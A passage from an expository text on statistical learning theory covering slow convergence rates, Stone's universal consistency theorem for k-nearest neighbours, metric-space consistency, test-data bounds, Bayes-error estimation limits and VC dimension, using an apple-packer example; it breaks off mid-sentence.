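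How slowly the unseen mass falls depends on how many points have similar probabilities. Berend and Kontorovich measure this by the plateau length, the largest number of points whose probabilities lie within a factor of two of one another. If the plateau length is finite, the unseen mass is at most a constant times the plateau length divided by n. With probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the plateau length is 1, and doubling the sample halves that bound. With p_i proportional to 1/i², the plateaus grow without limit and the unseen mass falls like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. With p_i proportional to 1/(i ln² i), the plateaus grow faster still. When the plateau length is infinite, no general bound holds, and u_n can fall more slowly than any rate fixed in advance.

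As in the fixed-sample proof, the points can be replaced by intervals, here of lengths p_1, p_2, …, with X uniform on [0, 1]. Convergence can be just as slow even when this distribution of X is completely known, because the difficulty is in how the labels depend on X. Some natural smoothness conditions on η do not remove this difficulty either.

### Slow rates when the labels are noisy

The 1996 book's stronger theorem, which holds for all n, has Bayes error L* = 0, whereas Devroye's 1982 theorem allowed any Bayes error strictly between zero and one half. The book leaves the noisy version as an exercise. One way to solve it is to make the labels of some cases pure noise.

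Suppose the packer's machine fails on 20 per cent of the apples and returns no measurements, and that half of these apples are rotten. Every classifier misclassifies half of them, which adds 0.1 to its error. The other 80 per cent follow the noise-free construction, where a perfect classifier exists. The Bayes error is therefore 0.1, and a rule's excess error is 0.8 times its error on the apples with measurements. The failed measurements only make learning harder, because they use up examples without revealing any of the labels b_i.

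For a general Bayes error L*, the construction makes a fraction 2L* of the cases pure noise, so the excess error is (1 − 2L*) times the error on the remaining cases. To keep the excess above a_n, we apply the noise-free theorem to the sequence a_n/(1 − 2L*), starting at the sample size where it drops below 1/16.

Noise spread over all cases has the same effect. If every label is wrong with probability L*, a classifier that contradicts b_i at point i errs there with probability 1 − L* instead of L*. The difference is 1 − 2L*, the same factor as before, and the rule still has to guess b_i at every point it has not seen.

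The factor must shrink to zero as L* approaches one half. Tossing a coin gives an excess error of exactly 1/2 − L* under any distribution with Bayes error L*, so no lower bound that holds for all rules can be larger. Devroye and Lugosi include this limit in their restatement of the 1982 theorem, in which the expected error is at least the smaller of L* + a_n and 1/2 for infinitely many n. If L* is below one half, the cap of 1/2 affects only finitely many sample sizes, because a_n tends to zero.

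## Why consistent rules still exist, and what data can certify

Five years before Devroye's paper, Charles Stone had proved that a very simple rule approaches the Bayes error under every distribution. The k-nearest-neighbour rule finds the k examples closest to a new case and gives the case the majority label among them. Stone's theorem of 1977 states:

If k grows without limit and k/n tends to zero as n grows, then E L_n tends to L* for every distribution of (X, Y) with X in d-dimensional Euclidean space.

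Setting k to about √n meets both conditions. The packer then consults 10 apples out of 100, and 1,000 out of a million. Pestov (2025) recounts in *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* that k-NN was the first learning rule proved to be universally consistent.

### Why the number of votes must grow

Take again the example in which every label is 1 with probability 0.9, so that L* = 0.10 and the single nearest neighbour gives an error of 0.18. More votes bring the error down quickly:

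| Number of neighbours k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the limit | 0.180 | 0.122 | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.101 |

*A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (Pestov, 2022) gives an exact formula for these gains. If p is the probability of label 1, going from 2j + 1 votes to 2j + 3 lowers the error by C(2j+1, j) × (2p − 1)² × (p(1 − p))^(j+1), where C(2j+1, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the 2j + 1 votes.

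If the number of votes k is fixed, the limiting error usually stays above L*. Cesa-Bianchi bounds it for any fixed odd k by L* + 2√(L*/k). If L* = 0, the limiting error is zero even with k = 1, so k has to grow only because labels can be noisy. The other condition, that k/n tends to zero, keeps the voting examples close to the case being classified. If the packer always consulted a tenth of the sample, the vote would include very different apples however large the sample was.

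### Three conditions and a proof in two parts

Stone's proof covers any rule that estimates η(x), the probability of label 1 at x, by a weighted average of the labels in the sample,

η_n(x) = Σ W_i(x) Y_i,

and predicts 1 where this estimate exceeds one half. The weights W_i(x) are non-negative, add up to 1 and depend only on x and the sample points. For k nearest neighbours, each of the k closest examples has weight 1/k and the others have weight 0. The rule is universally consistent if, for every distribution of X, the weights satisfy three conditions:

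- No region has too much influence: there is a constant c such that E Σ W_i(X) f(X_i) ≤ c E f(X) for every non-negative function f with a finite average.
- Votes become local: for every distance a > 0, the expected total weight of examples farther than a from X tends to zero.
- No single example dominates: the expected value of the largest weight tends to zero.

A good estimate of η is enough for good classification. Where the rule and the Bayes classifier disagree, the rule's extra error at x is |2η(x) − 1|, twice the distance from η(x) to one half. The estimate η_n(x) then lies on the other side of one half, or exactly on it, so this extra error is at most 2|η_n(x) − η(x)|. Averaging over cases gives

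E L_n − L* ≤ 2 E|η_n(X) − η(X)|.

The proof splits the difference inside the average into two sums:

η_n(X) − η(X) = Σ W_i(X)(Y_i − η(X_i)) + Σ W_i(X)(η(X_i) − η(X)).

The first sum is the noise left after averaging the labels. Once the sample points are fixed, the labels are independent, and each term Y_i − η(X_i) has mean zero and variance at most 1/4. The mean square of the sum is therefore at most a quarter of the expected largest weight, which tends to zero by the third condition. For k nearest neighbours the bound is 1/(4k), so with 100 neighbours the noise is typically no more than 0.05. The same bound holds for every distribution.

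The second sum is the approximation error, which arises because the neighbours are not at X itself. If η is continuous and vanishes outside a bounded region, nearby points have nearly equal values of η, and the second condition is enough. In general η may jump at infinitely many places, but by a standard theorem of analysis there is a continuous function η*, zero outside a bounded region, whose average distance from η is at most ε. Replacing η by η* at X adds at most ε to the error on average, and replacing it at the neighbours adds at most cε, by the first condition applied to f = |η − η*|. The approximation error is therefore at most (1 + c)ε plus a term that tends to zero. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the approximation error tends to zero.

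For k nearest neighbours, the second condition holds because any ball around a typical case has some positive probability q. The ball therefore contains about qn examples, which is more than k once k/n is below q. The first condition depends on geometry. On a line, leaving ties aside, a point can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most k points to its left and k to its right, so it gets at most 2k votes and c = 2 works. In a plane, the area around a point can be divided into narrow wedges. Within each wedge, only the k points closest to the centre can have the centre among their k nearest neighbours, because any point farther out is closer to those k points than to the centre. The number of wedges needed grows with the dimension but stays finite.

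Other rules achieve universal consistency by the same balance. A histogram rule divides the space into cubes of side h and takes a majority vote in each cube. It is consistent if h tends to zero while n h^d grows without limit. Decision trees need leaves that shrink while the number of examples in each leaf grows.

A rule that can represent every pattern may still be inconsistent. Cesa-Bianchi shows this with a decision tree that always makes the split with the largest immediate reduction in error. Suppose 10 per cent of cases lie in a small square with vertical stripes of alternating labels, each narrower than the last, and 90 per cent lie in another square with a two-by-two checkerboard. A cut down the middle of the checkerboard followed by a cut across each half would classify it perfectly, but the first cut alone does not reduce the error. The tree therefore keeps splitting stripes for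 ever, and its error stays above 0.45 even though L* = 0.

### How consistency fits with the lower bounds

The noise bound does not depend on the distribution P, so the slow convergence must come from the approximation error. That error depends on P through how close two points must be for η* to be nearly equal at both, and through how many examples it takes before the k nearest lie that close.

The same point is easiest to see in the countable domains of the two lower-bound proofs, where the expected error of a rule that memorises labels is at most the unseen mass u_n. If T_m is again the tail beyond the m most common points, then for any m,

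u_n ≤ T_m + (1 − p_m)^n.

We can bring the error to ε or less by choosing m so that T_m is at most ε/2, and then n large enough that the other term is too. Such m and n exist for every distribution of this kind, so the memorising rule is consistent on all of them. But no fixed m or n works for all of them. The fixed-sample theorem uses the second term. With K equally likely points, p_m is 1/K, and for any given n, K can be made so large that n samples are too few to make this term small. The slow-rate theorem uses the first term, with a single distribution whose tail T_m shrinks as slowly as desired.

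Stone's rule behaves the same way on the version of Devroye's construction that splits the interval from 0 to 1 into ten billion cells with unrelated labels. With 100 million examples, neighbouring examples are about 100 cells apart, so their vote is worthless. With 10^22 examples and k = √n, the 10^11 nearest neighbours span about a tenth of a cell, so their vote is nearly always right.

### Beyond Euclidean space

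The packer might record a whole spectrum of reflected light for each apple instead of two numbers. Each case is then a curve, and the space of curves has infinitely many dimensions. The nearest-neighbour rule can still run, because it needs only a distance between cases, but Stone's proof may fail.

In an infinite-dimensional space, any number of points can lie at distance 1 from a centre in mutually perpendicular directions. These points are √2 apart, so the centre is the nearest neighbour of them all. A few cases can then affect the votes on many others, and no constant c limits their influence. Györfi and Weiss (2020), in *Universal consistency and rates of convergence of multiclass prototype algorithms in metric spaces*, point out that the resulting failures occur even in commonly used spaces with Gaussian distributions.

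Pestov determined in which complete, separable metric spaces the k-nearest-neighbour rule is universally consistent. A separable space contains a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point, as the fractions do on the real line. The rule is universally consistent in such a space if and only if, for every distribution and every integrable function, the function's average over a ball around x tends to its value at x as the ball shrinks, for almost every x. This condition is natural because the vote at x estimates the average of η over a small ball. An equivalent geometric condition goes back to Jun-iti Nagata and David Preiss. Roughly, the space must be a union of countably many pieces, each with a limit on how many nearby cases can share one nearest neighbour. Where the condition fails, there is a distribution with L* = 0 under which the rule's error does not tend to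 zero.

A 2006 theorem by Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader required the ball averages to converge only in a weaker sense, but Cérou later noticed that the proof needed the stronger one. Pestov shows that the weaker condition is not enough, and corrects an earlier claim that the rule is universally consistent in the Heisenberg group, which satisfies only that condition. The rule fails even on the real line if the usual distance is replaced with a certain alternative under which the same points still count as close together.

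Other rules succeed where nearest neighbours fail. For complete separable spaces, the existence of some universally consistent rule follows from a classical theorem: one can encode each case as a single real number, reversibly and measurably, and apply Stone's rule to the codes. Such a code scrambles all distances, so it is of little practical use. Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Bayes consistency in metric spaces*, describe a rule called OptiNet that works with the distances themselves. For each distance γ between two sample points, it does the following:

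1. It selects prototypes from the sample that are at least γ apart, adding more until no further sample point qualifies.
2. It gives each prototype the majority label of the sample points closest to it.
3. It computes an upper bound on the error, which rises with the mistakes on the sample and with the number of prototypes.

OptiNet then uses the γ with the lowest bound and gives each new case the label of its nearest prototype. The proof uses a version of the unseen mass, the probability that a new case is farther than γ from every example. In a separable space this probability tends to zero for every distribution, at a rate that depends on the distribution, and the number of prototypes grows more slowly than n. Györfi and Weiss later proved consistency in the same spaces for a simpler rule, Proto-NN, which takes its prototypes from a separate unlabelled sample and labels each one by a vote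 among the labelled examples around it.

Hanneke and colleagues also showed that a metric space has a universally consistent rule if and only if it is essentially separable, which means that every probability distribution on it puts all its mass on some separable part. Whether any space violates this condition depends on whether real-valued measurable cardinals exist. These are very large infinite sets, and the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove that they exist. Pestov's *A learning problem whose consistency is equivalent to the non-existence…* (2020) connects the consistency of the nearest-neighbour rule in non-separable spaces to the same question.

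If such a space exists, every rule fails there in a stronger sense than in either of Devroye's theorems. In one of the proof's two cases, the space has a family of classifiers, any two of which disagree on at least a fraction ε of inputs, and a probability distribution over the family that gives every countable subfamily probability zero. Fix an infinite sequence of sample points. For each n, there are only 2^n ways to label the first n points, so the learner can return only countably many classifiers over all n. Each of these is less than ε/2 away from at most one member of the family. If the target is drawn at random from the family, then with probability one the learner's classifier differs from it by at least ε/2 at every sample size. The error therefore never approaches L*, whereas the error of Stone's rule in Euclidean space always converges to it. This problem does not arise with any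 ordinary data source.

### There is no best rule

Universal consistency does not single out one rule as the best. An exercise in the 1996 book is to prove that there is no "super-classifier", meaning that for every rule g_n there are a universally consistent rule and a distribution for which that rule has a strictly smaller expected error than g_n at every n.

A short proof uses the slow-rate theorem, which supplies a distribution with L* = 0 under which the expected error of g_n is positive for every n. Let b be the correct labelling for that distribution. The rival rule returns b as long as b fits every example, and switches permanently to k nearest neighbours at the first contradiction. Under the chosen distribution, no example contradicts b, so the rival makes no mistakes and has a lower expected error than g_n at every sample size.

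The rival is also universally consistent. Let L(b) be the error of b under any other distribution. If L(b) = 0, the rival is perfect. Otherwise, b labels all n examples correctly with probability (1 − L(b))^n, which tends to zero, and once b mislabels an example, the rival behaves like Stone's rule. For example, if b mislabels 5 per cent of an orchard's apples, the probability that it labels 200 examples correctly is about 1 in 29,000.

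So a packer can build any guess about the orchard into a rule and keep universal consistency. Cesa-Bianchi notes that a rule that is not consistent may still be the better choice in practice, because it may have the smaller error at the sample sizes available.

Consistency also does not imply that each additional example helps. Suppose X = 0 with label 1 in 10 per cent of cases, and otherwise X is spread evenly between −1000 and 1000 with label 0. The nearest-neighbour rule has an expected error of 0.18 with one example and 0.191 with two. The 1996 book conjectured that every universally consistent rule has an expected error that rises at some n under some distribution. Pestov's 2022 paper refutes this by constructing a universally consistent rule whose expected error never rises under any distribution. The rule takes majority votes in cells and splits a cell only when the examples in it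 have sufficiently mixed labels, because splitting a cell whose labels are almost all the same can raise the error. By the slow-rate theorem, the rule's expected error can still fall arbitrarily slowly.

### What test data certify

No theorem lets the packer predict how well a rule will do in an unknown orchard. After choosing a classifier, the packer can find out how well it does by testing it on apples that were not used to choose it.

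Let L be the error probability of a fixed classifier and let L̂ be the share of m independent test cases that it mislabels. An inequality of Wassily Hoeffding gives

P{|L̂ − L| > ε} ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

With 10,000 test cases, the right-hand side is 5 per cent at ε = 0.0136, so the measured error is within about 0.014 of the true error with probability at least 95 per cent, whatever the distribution and however the packer arrived at the classifier. Halving the margin requires four times as many test cases. The bound is loose when errors are rare. For a classifier with an error of 0.05, the typical margin is about 0.004.

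This guarantee holds even under Devroye's bad distributions. A rule that memorises labels makes no mistakes there on the examples it learned from, but it is wrong nearly half the time on fresh apples. The test shows this at once, so a packer who cannot learn a good rule can still tell that the rule has failed.

In *Automatic Pattern Recognition* (1988), Devroye uses test data to choose among many candidate classifiers. With N candidates and m test cases, the probability that any measured error is off by more than ε is at most 2N e^(−2mε²). For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 test cases, all the measured errors are within 0.023 of the truth with at least 95 per cent probability, and the candidate that does best on the test then has a true error within 0.046 of the best available. Testing 1,000 candidates instead of one widens the margin by only about 70 per cent. The training examples may be dependent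 or corrupted, since only the test cases have to be independent draws from the right distribution.

The packer can choose the number of neighbours this way. There are only n possible values of k, and Devroye shows that the selected rule is universally consistent as long as the number of test cases grows faster than log n. But the method fails if the candidates include all possible classifiers. Some of them match every test label and predict 0 everywhere else, so a perfect test score is not evidence of accuracy, however many test cases there are. Another way to control the choice is structural risk minimisation, which penalises richer classes of candidates.

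### The Bayes error remains out of reach

Suppose the packer's test gives an error of 0.30. Whether a better rule or more apples could reduce it depends on L*. Since L* cannot exceed the error of any classifier, the test data show that it is at most about 0.314, allowing for sampling error. They do not give a comparable lower bound.

For every sample size n, every method of estimating L* from n examples and every ε > 0, there is a distribution under which the estimate is off by at least 1/4 − ε on average.

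The proof compares two kinds of orchard, both with m equally common kinds of apple. In the first, each apple's label is a separate fair coin toss, so L* = 1/2. In the second, a single fair coin toss for each kind sets the label of every apple of that kind, so L* = 0. The difference can show up in the data only when a kind appears more than once, because two apples of the same kind can have different labels only in the first orchard. If all n examples are of different kinds, the labels are n fair coin tosses in either orchard, so the data can't be used to distinguish them. Any estimate t of L* then has error |t − 1/2| in the first orchard and |t| in the second. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so their average is at least 1/4.

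Increasing m makes repeats rare, because the probability of any repeat is at most n²/(2m), which tends to zero as m grows. For 10,000 examples and ten billion kinds, this probability is at most 0.005, so the average error is at least 0.248 in one of the orchards. A questionnaire with 60 yes-or-no questions has enough possible answers to give the same bound for 100 million examples. The constant 1/4 is the best possible, because L* always lies between 0 and 1/2, so a packer who ignores the data and answers 1/4 is never off by more than 1/4.

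Estimates of the Bayes error L* can be universally consistent but not uniformly consistent. The test error of a universally consistent rule, for example, converges to L* under every distribution as the training and test sets grow. But no sample size makes any estimate accurate for all distributions, and the slow-rate theorem implies that an estimate based on a rule's test error can converge arbitrarily slowly.

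The packer can therefore measure a classifier's error but generally cannot measure how far that error is above the optimum, L*. The exception is a classifier with very low test error. If the test error is 0.01, the true error is at most about 0.024, so the excess over L* is also at most about 0.024. With a test error of 0.30, the excess could be anything from zero to about 0.31.

A flat learning curve does not show that a rule is close to the Bayes error either. On the slowly learnable distribution with p_i proportional to 1/(i ln² i), where the Bayes error is zero, a memorising rule has an error of 0.043 at 10,000 examples. Doubling the sample lowers this by less than half a percentage point. Hoeffding's bound does not guarantee that 10,000 test cases would detect so small a drop, so the curve would look flat.

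## Assumptions on the distribution that restore a rate

Devroye's two limits mean that any rate of convergence has to rest on an assumption about the distribution of (X, Y), but many natural assumptions are too weak. An exercise in the 1996 book lists four that leave both limits essentially intact:

- X is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1.
- X is uniform on that interval, and η, the probability of label 1, has derivatives of every order at each point below 1.
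- X lies in the plane, and η never rises as one moves away from the origin in a straight line.
- X lies in the plane, measurements determine the labels, and the points with label 1 form a compact convex set containing the origin.

The earlier division of the interval into cells covers the first assumption. For the two assumptions about the plane, let X take values among K points on a circle around the origin. Each ray from the origin meets the circle once, so the third assumption does not link the labels of different points. Convexity does not link them either, because the convex hull of the origin and any set of points labelled 1 contains none of the other points. Every labelling of the K points therefore remains possible, and the coin-tossing proof still applies.

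### Wiggles finer than the sample

Smoothness alone does not guarantee a rate. It means that nearby apples have similar chances of being rotten, but "nearby" can mean closer together than any two apples in the sample.

Divide the interval into K equal cells and toss a coin for each. Within a cell, let η start at one half, move to 0 or 1 (as the coin decides) over the first 1 per cent of the cell's width, stay there, and return to one half over the last 1 per cent. Curves exist that do this with derivatives of every order. The labels are now uncertain for 2 per cent of cases, so the Bayes error is at most 0.01 instead of zero, and steeper transitions would make it smaller still. In a cell without examples, a rule can only guess. Averaged over the coin tosses, its excess error is at least

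0.98 × 1/2 × (1 − 1/K)^n,

which is close to one half if K is much larger than n. The slope of η reaches at least 50K. It is finite for every K, but no single bound covers all K.

The construction for the slow-rate theorem uses cells of lengths p_1, p_2, … that crowd together towards 1, where the slope of η grows without bound. Requiring η to be smooth at 1 as well rules this out, because the slope is then bounded. The k-nearest-neighbour rule with k near n^(2/3) then has excess error at most c/n^(1/3), where c depends on η. Every such distribution therefore has the same rate, but the fixed-sample limit still holds because c can be arbitrarily large.

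### One bound on η for all distributions

A sample size that serves every distribution requires a limit on η that is the same for every distribution. The usual choice is a Hölder condition. For an exponent β between 0 and 1 and a constant L, both fixed in advance, it requires

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^β for all x and x′.

When β = 1, this condition limits the slope of η to L. When β > 1, η must have derivatives up to order k, the largest integer below β, and its Taylor polynomial of order k around x must approximate η(x′) to within L‖x − x′‖^β.

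Under this condition, narrow wiggles must be shallow. Suppose the packer takes d measurements, each between 0 and 1, and η wiggles around one half in each of q^d cubes of side 1/q. For β up to 1, η can then move at most L/(2q)^β away from one half, so a wrong guess adds an error of order q^(−β) at most. Detecting which way η moves in a cube is like detecting which way a coin is biased, which takes about 1/h² tosses for a bias of size h. The packer therefore needs about q^(2β) examples per cube, or q^(2β+d) in total. With n examples, the packer can detect wiggles down to a width of about n^(−1/(2β+d)), and missing finer ones adds an error of order n^(−β/(2β+d)) at most.

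This calculation lets η stay near one half everywhere, which is the hardest case. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, combine the Hölder condition with a margin condition that limits how often this happens:

P{0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t} ≤ C_0 t^α for every t > 0.

With α = 0 this is no restriction, and a larger α makes doubtful cases rarer. If η passes through one half at a steady slope and X has a bounded density, then α = 1, because halving t halves the share of doubtful apples. Wiggles of depth q^(−β) can then affect only a share of about q^(−αβ) of all cases, and the loss falls to q^(−β(1+α)). Audibert and Tsybakov prove that some rule satisfies, for every n and every distribution that meets the conditions,

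E L_n − L* ≤ C n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)),

where C does not depend on the distribution. When αβ ≤ d, they also prove a matching lower bound, so no rule achieves a better exponent.

Their rule fits a polynomial to the labels near x and predicts 1 if the fitted value is at least one half. The probability that this estimate of η(x) is off by δ or more is at most C_1 exp(−C_2 n^(2β/(2β+d)) δ²). The rule predicts the less likely label at x only if the estimate is off by at least |η(x) − 1/2|. This is very unlikely where η is far from one half, and where η is close to one half, a mistake raises the error probability only slightly.

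The theorem also requires the density of X to lie between two fixed positive constants on a bounded region without extremely thin spikes. If the density is allowed to approach zero, the best exponent drops to β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d).

The rates depend heavily on the number of measurements:

| Measurements d | Smoothness β | Data needed to halve the bound, α = 0 | Data needed to halve the bound, α = 1 |
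|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 times as much | 4 times |
| 10 | 1 | 4,096 times | 64 times |
| 10 | 2 | 128 times | 11 times |
| 100 | 1 | 5 × 10^30 times | 2 × 10^15 times |

For d = 10 and β = 1, the exponent is 1/12 without a margin condition and 1/6 with α = 1. Halving the bound on the excess error therefore takes 2^12 = 4096 times as much data in the first case and 2^6 = 64 times as much in the second. If the density may approach zero, the 64 becomes about 91. For d = 100, the guarantee is still uniform but useless in practice. Stronger assumptions about the structure of η can help. *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) treats an η composed in steps from smooth functions of a few variables each. The number of variables in a step then replaces d in the exponent.

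At the other extreme, η may always stay at least a fixed distance from one half. Audibert and Tsybakov show that the excess error then falls exponentially fast, however small β is. *Near-Exponential Convergence Rates for kNN Classification based on Boltzmann Margin* (2026) notes that nearest neighbours also reach an exponential rate under such a gap. But a continuous η cannot jump over one half, so the gap typically requires an empty space between the two kinds of apple. Without a gap, a rate faster than 1/n requires (α − 1)β > d, and η then cannot cross one half anywhere inside the region.

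### Why the spread of X matters too

The first assumption in the exercise restricts only the distribution of X, and it does not restore a rate. Restricting only η does not restore one either. Suppose X can take any real value and is spread over K cells, each one unit wide. A bound on the slope of η still lets η vary by the same amount within every cell, however large K is, and a sample much smaller than K has no observations in most cells.

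Gadat, Klein and Marteau (2016), in *Classification in General Finite Dimensional Spaces with the k-Nearest Neighbor Rule*, prove that with β = 1 and a margin condition, no rule is uniformly consistent on an unbounded space without further conditions on the distribution of X. For every rule, every sample size and any number below 4^(−α) (1/4 when α = 1), some distribution gives an excess error above that number. They also show that two conditions together restore a rate, and that uniform consistency fails if either is dropped. The first is that X rarely falls where its density is very low. The second is that every small ball around x has probability at least a fixed fraction of the density at x times the ball's volume.

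When the density is bounded below on a bounded region, ordinary k-nearest neighbours provably achieves the best rate for β = 1, with k of about n^(2/(2+d)). With ten measurements per example (d = 10) and a million examples (n = 10^6), k is about ten. The ordinary rule's rate does not improve further when β is above 1.

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, argue that the variation of η should be measured over balls containing a given share of the cases, rather than over a given distance. If all soft apples are rotten and all firm ones are sound, for example, η jumps from 0 to 1, yet nearest neighbours makes mistakes only close to the jump. They therefore require η(x) to differ from the average of η over a ball around x by at most L times the s-th power of the ball's probability. Multiplying all distances by the same factor does not change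 this condition. The exponent of the rate becomes s(1+α)/(2s+1), which does not contain d. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that on a regular bounded region with density bounded below, a Hölder condition implies this one with s = β/d, which gives the same rate as before.

### Knowing the distribution of X

Suppose the packer has measured so many uncut apples that the distribution of X is known exactly. This does not help with the class of all classifiers, but it can help with a smaller class H. Let the distance between two classifiers be the probability that they disagree on a random case. An ε-cover of H is a finite list of classifiers such that every member of H lies within ε of one on the list. In *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions* (1991), Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai showed that, for a known distribution of X, H is uniformly learnable if and only if it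 has an ε-cover for every ε > 0.

Kulkarni (1989) states the theorem with sample sizes in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*. If N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover, then (32/ε) ln(N(ε/2)/δ) examples are enough for an error below ε with probability 1 − δ. The learner picks the classifier on an ε/2-cover that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. At least log₂((1 − δ)N(2ε)) examples are necessary. This lower bound follows from the counting argument used earlier for non-separable spaces. The learner has at most 2^n possible answers given n sample points, and each answer is close to at most one of N(2ε) widely separated targets.

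The learner needs to know the distribution of X to draw up the list. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) points out that the theorem gives a separate algorithm for each distribution, or equivalently one algorithm that takes the distribution as an input.

Convex sets show how much knowing the distribution of X can help. A convex set can contain any chosen subset of the points on a circle and exclude the rest, so convex sets are not uniformly learnable if X may have any distribution. Suppose instead that X is uniform on a square, which we divide into 80 × 80 cells. The boundary of a convex set crosses each grid line at most twice, so it passes through fewer than 320 of the 6,400 cells. The cells entirely inside the set therefore approximate it to within 5 per cent of the square's area. In each row these cells form a single run, which leaves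 at most 3,241 possibilities per row and 3,241^80 in all. By Kulkarni's formula, about 208,000 examples bring the error below 10 per cent with 95 per cent probability, for every convex set. Finite VC dimension is a stricter condition, which a class must meet to be learnable under every distribution of X.

A rule that fits the sample can fail even when the class has a small cover. Kulkarni considers the class that contains all finite sets of points in [0, 1] and the whole interval, with X uniform. Finite sets have probability zero, so any one of them and the whole interval form a cover of size two, and a single example almost surely shows which of the two is right. But if the target is the whole interval, the finite set of sample points also fits every example, yet it misclassifies nearly every new case.

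The class of all measurable sets on [0, 1] fails the test, even for uniform X. Let c_j be the set of numbers whose j-th binary digit is 1. Any two different digits disagree with probability 1/2, so no classifier can be within less than 1/4 of both corresponding sets. A cover with accuracy finer than 1/4 would therefore need a separate member for each of infinitely many digits. Even the sets c_j alone are impossible to learn uniformly, because after 20 examples about one digit in a million still fits all the labels by chance, which leaves infinitely many candidates.

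A learner may know that the distribution of X belongs to some family without knowing which member it is. Benedek and Itai conjectured that H is then uniformly learnable if, at each accuracy, a single bound on the size of the cover holds for every distribution in the family. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?*, recount that this condition is necessary but that Dudley, Kulkarni, Richardson and Zeitouni found a counterexample to its sufficiency.

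There may be no simple criterion. Lechner and Ben-David (2023), in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning*, prove that no whole-number dimension determines how many examples such problems need. If one did, each value of the dimension would have a function giving a sufficient sample size for every tolerance, and these functions would form a countable list. But one can always construct a function that eventually exceeds every function on a countable list, and some learnable problem needs samples that large. They also rule out any countable list of conditions that one can certify from finite parts of the problem, the form most known criteria take.

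### Where the assumptions can come from

The 1996 book argues that all theorems of this kind have little practical value because nobody can tell from the examples whether η is, say, twice differentiable. The examples indeed cannot reveal this, for the same reason that no sample size guarantees a good estimate of the Bayes error. Labels that look like coin tosses fit a perfectly smooth η that is constant at one half, but they fit equally well an η that jumps between 0 and 1 across a huge number of narrow cells.

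If η is less smooth than the packer assumed, nearest neighbours with k of about n^(2/(2+d)) loses its guaranteed rate but remains consistent, because it still satisfies Stone's conditions. The packer does not need to know the margin exponent α, which appears in the rate but not in the rule. Hopkins and colleagues add that the standard lower bounds rely on contrived distributions. This is a reason to study restricted families, but it does not determine which family the packer should choose.

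Knowledge of the subject sometimes justifies a smoothness assumption. Suppose an apple's true firmness lies between 0 and 10 kilograms, and the packer's machine adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of 1 kilogram, independent of everything else. Let η(x) be the probability of rot given the reading x. Its slope equals the covariance between label and true firmness among apples with that reading, divided by σ². The standard deviation is at most 1/2 for the label and at most 5 for true firmness, so the slope is at most 2.5 per kilogram, however erratically rot depends on true firmness. If the probability of rot fluctuates with true firmness on a scale much finer than the machine's error, those fluctuations raise the Bayes error instead of slowing the approach to it. The packer can study the machine's error by measuring the same apples repeatedly, without cutting any open.

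## VC dimension: which classes allow uniform learning

A packer who can't justify any assumption about the distribution can still get a guarantee that covers every orchard with one sample size, but only if the target is L_H = inf L(h), the error of the best classifier in a class H chosen in advance, instead of the Bayes error. If H contains only the firmness cut-offs, Devroye's bad distributions don't break this guarantee. When coin tosses decide the labels of a huge number of kinds, even the best cut-off is wrong nearly half the time, so a rule that does no better than guessing is already close to L_H.

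The fixed-sample theorem rules out uniform learning for the class of all classifiers. The VC dimension determines which classes allow it.

### Shattering

A class H shatters a finite set of inputs if, for every labelling of those inputs with 0 and 1, some classifier in H produces it. The VC dimension V of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters arbitrarily large finite sets. H need not shatter every set of size V.

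- **Firmness cut-offs have V = 1.** A cut-off can give one apple either label, but it cannot label only the firmer of two apples rotten.
- **Firmness ranges have V = 2.** No range contains the softest and the firmest of three apples but leaves out the middle one.
- **Half-planes have V = 3.** Such a classifier draws a straight line through the plane of weight and firmness and labels one side rotten. If three apples form a triangle, a line can cut off any corner, which gives all eight labellings. Among four apples, one may lie in the triangle formed by the others, and then no line cuts it off alone. Otherwise the four form a quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

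With d measurements, half-spaces have V = d + 1, and boxes that set a lower and an upper limit on each measurement have V = 2d. Convex sets in the plane have infinite V, because they shatter any finite set of points on a circle.

The V of a class can be much smaller than its number of classifiers and much larger than its number of parameters. Shattering m points takes 2^m classifiers, so a class of N classifiers has V ≤ log₂ N, but there are infinitely many cut-offs and their V is only 1. A class with one parameter, on the other hand, can have infinite V. For each number t between 0 and 1, let a classifier label x as 1 if sin(2πtx) is negative, which happens when the fractional part of tx exceeds one half, and as 0 otherwise. Multiplying t by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on moves each of its binary digits in turn to first place after the point. The label of 2^(i−1) is therefore the i-th binary digit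 of t, as long as t has an extra 1 at the end to avoid ties. For example, t = 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875, gives the points 1, 2 and 4 the labels 1, 0 and 1. Since t can have any number of digits, the class shatters arbitrarily large sets of such points, and V is infinite. It still cannot produce every labelling of every set. For example, no t gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels 1, 1, 0 and 1.

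### Random labels on a shattered set

If V is infinite, Devroye's proof works with a shattered set in place of the K points. Therefore, for every rule, every n and every ε > 0, some realizable distribution gives an expected error of at least 1/2 − ε. Devroye and Lugosi state this with an unspecified constant in place of 1/2 − ε, and credit the observation to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1989).

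If V is finite, spreading X evenly over V shattered points works only for small samples, because a sample much larger than V covers them all. A harder distribution gives V − 1 of the points probability 1/n each and puts the remaining mass on the last point, which always has label 0. After n examples, each rare point is still unseen with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 0.37, and a rule can only guess its label. For some labelling of the rare points, therefore,

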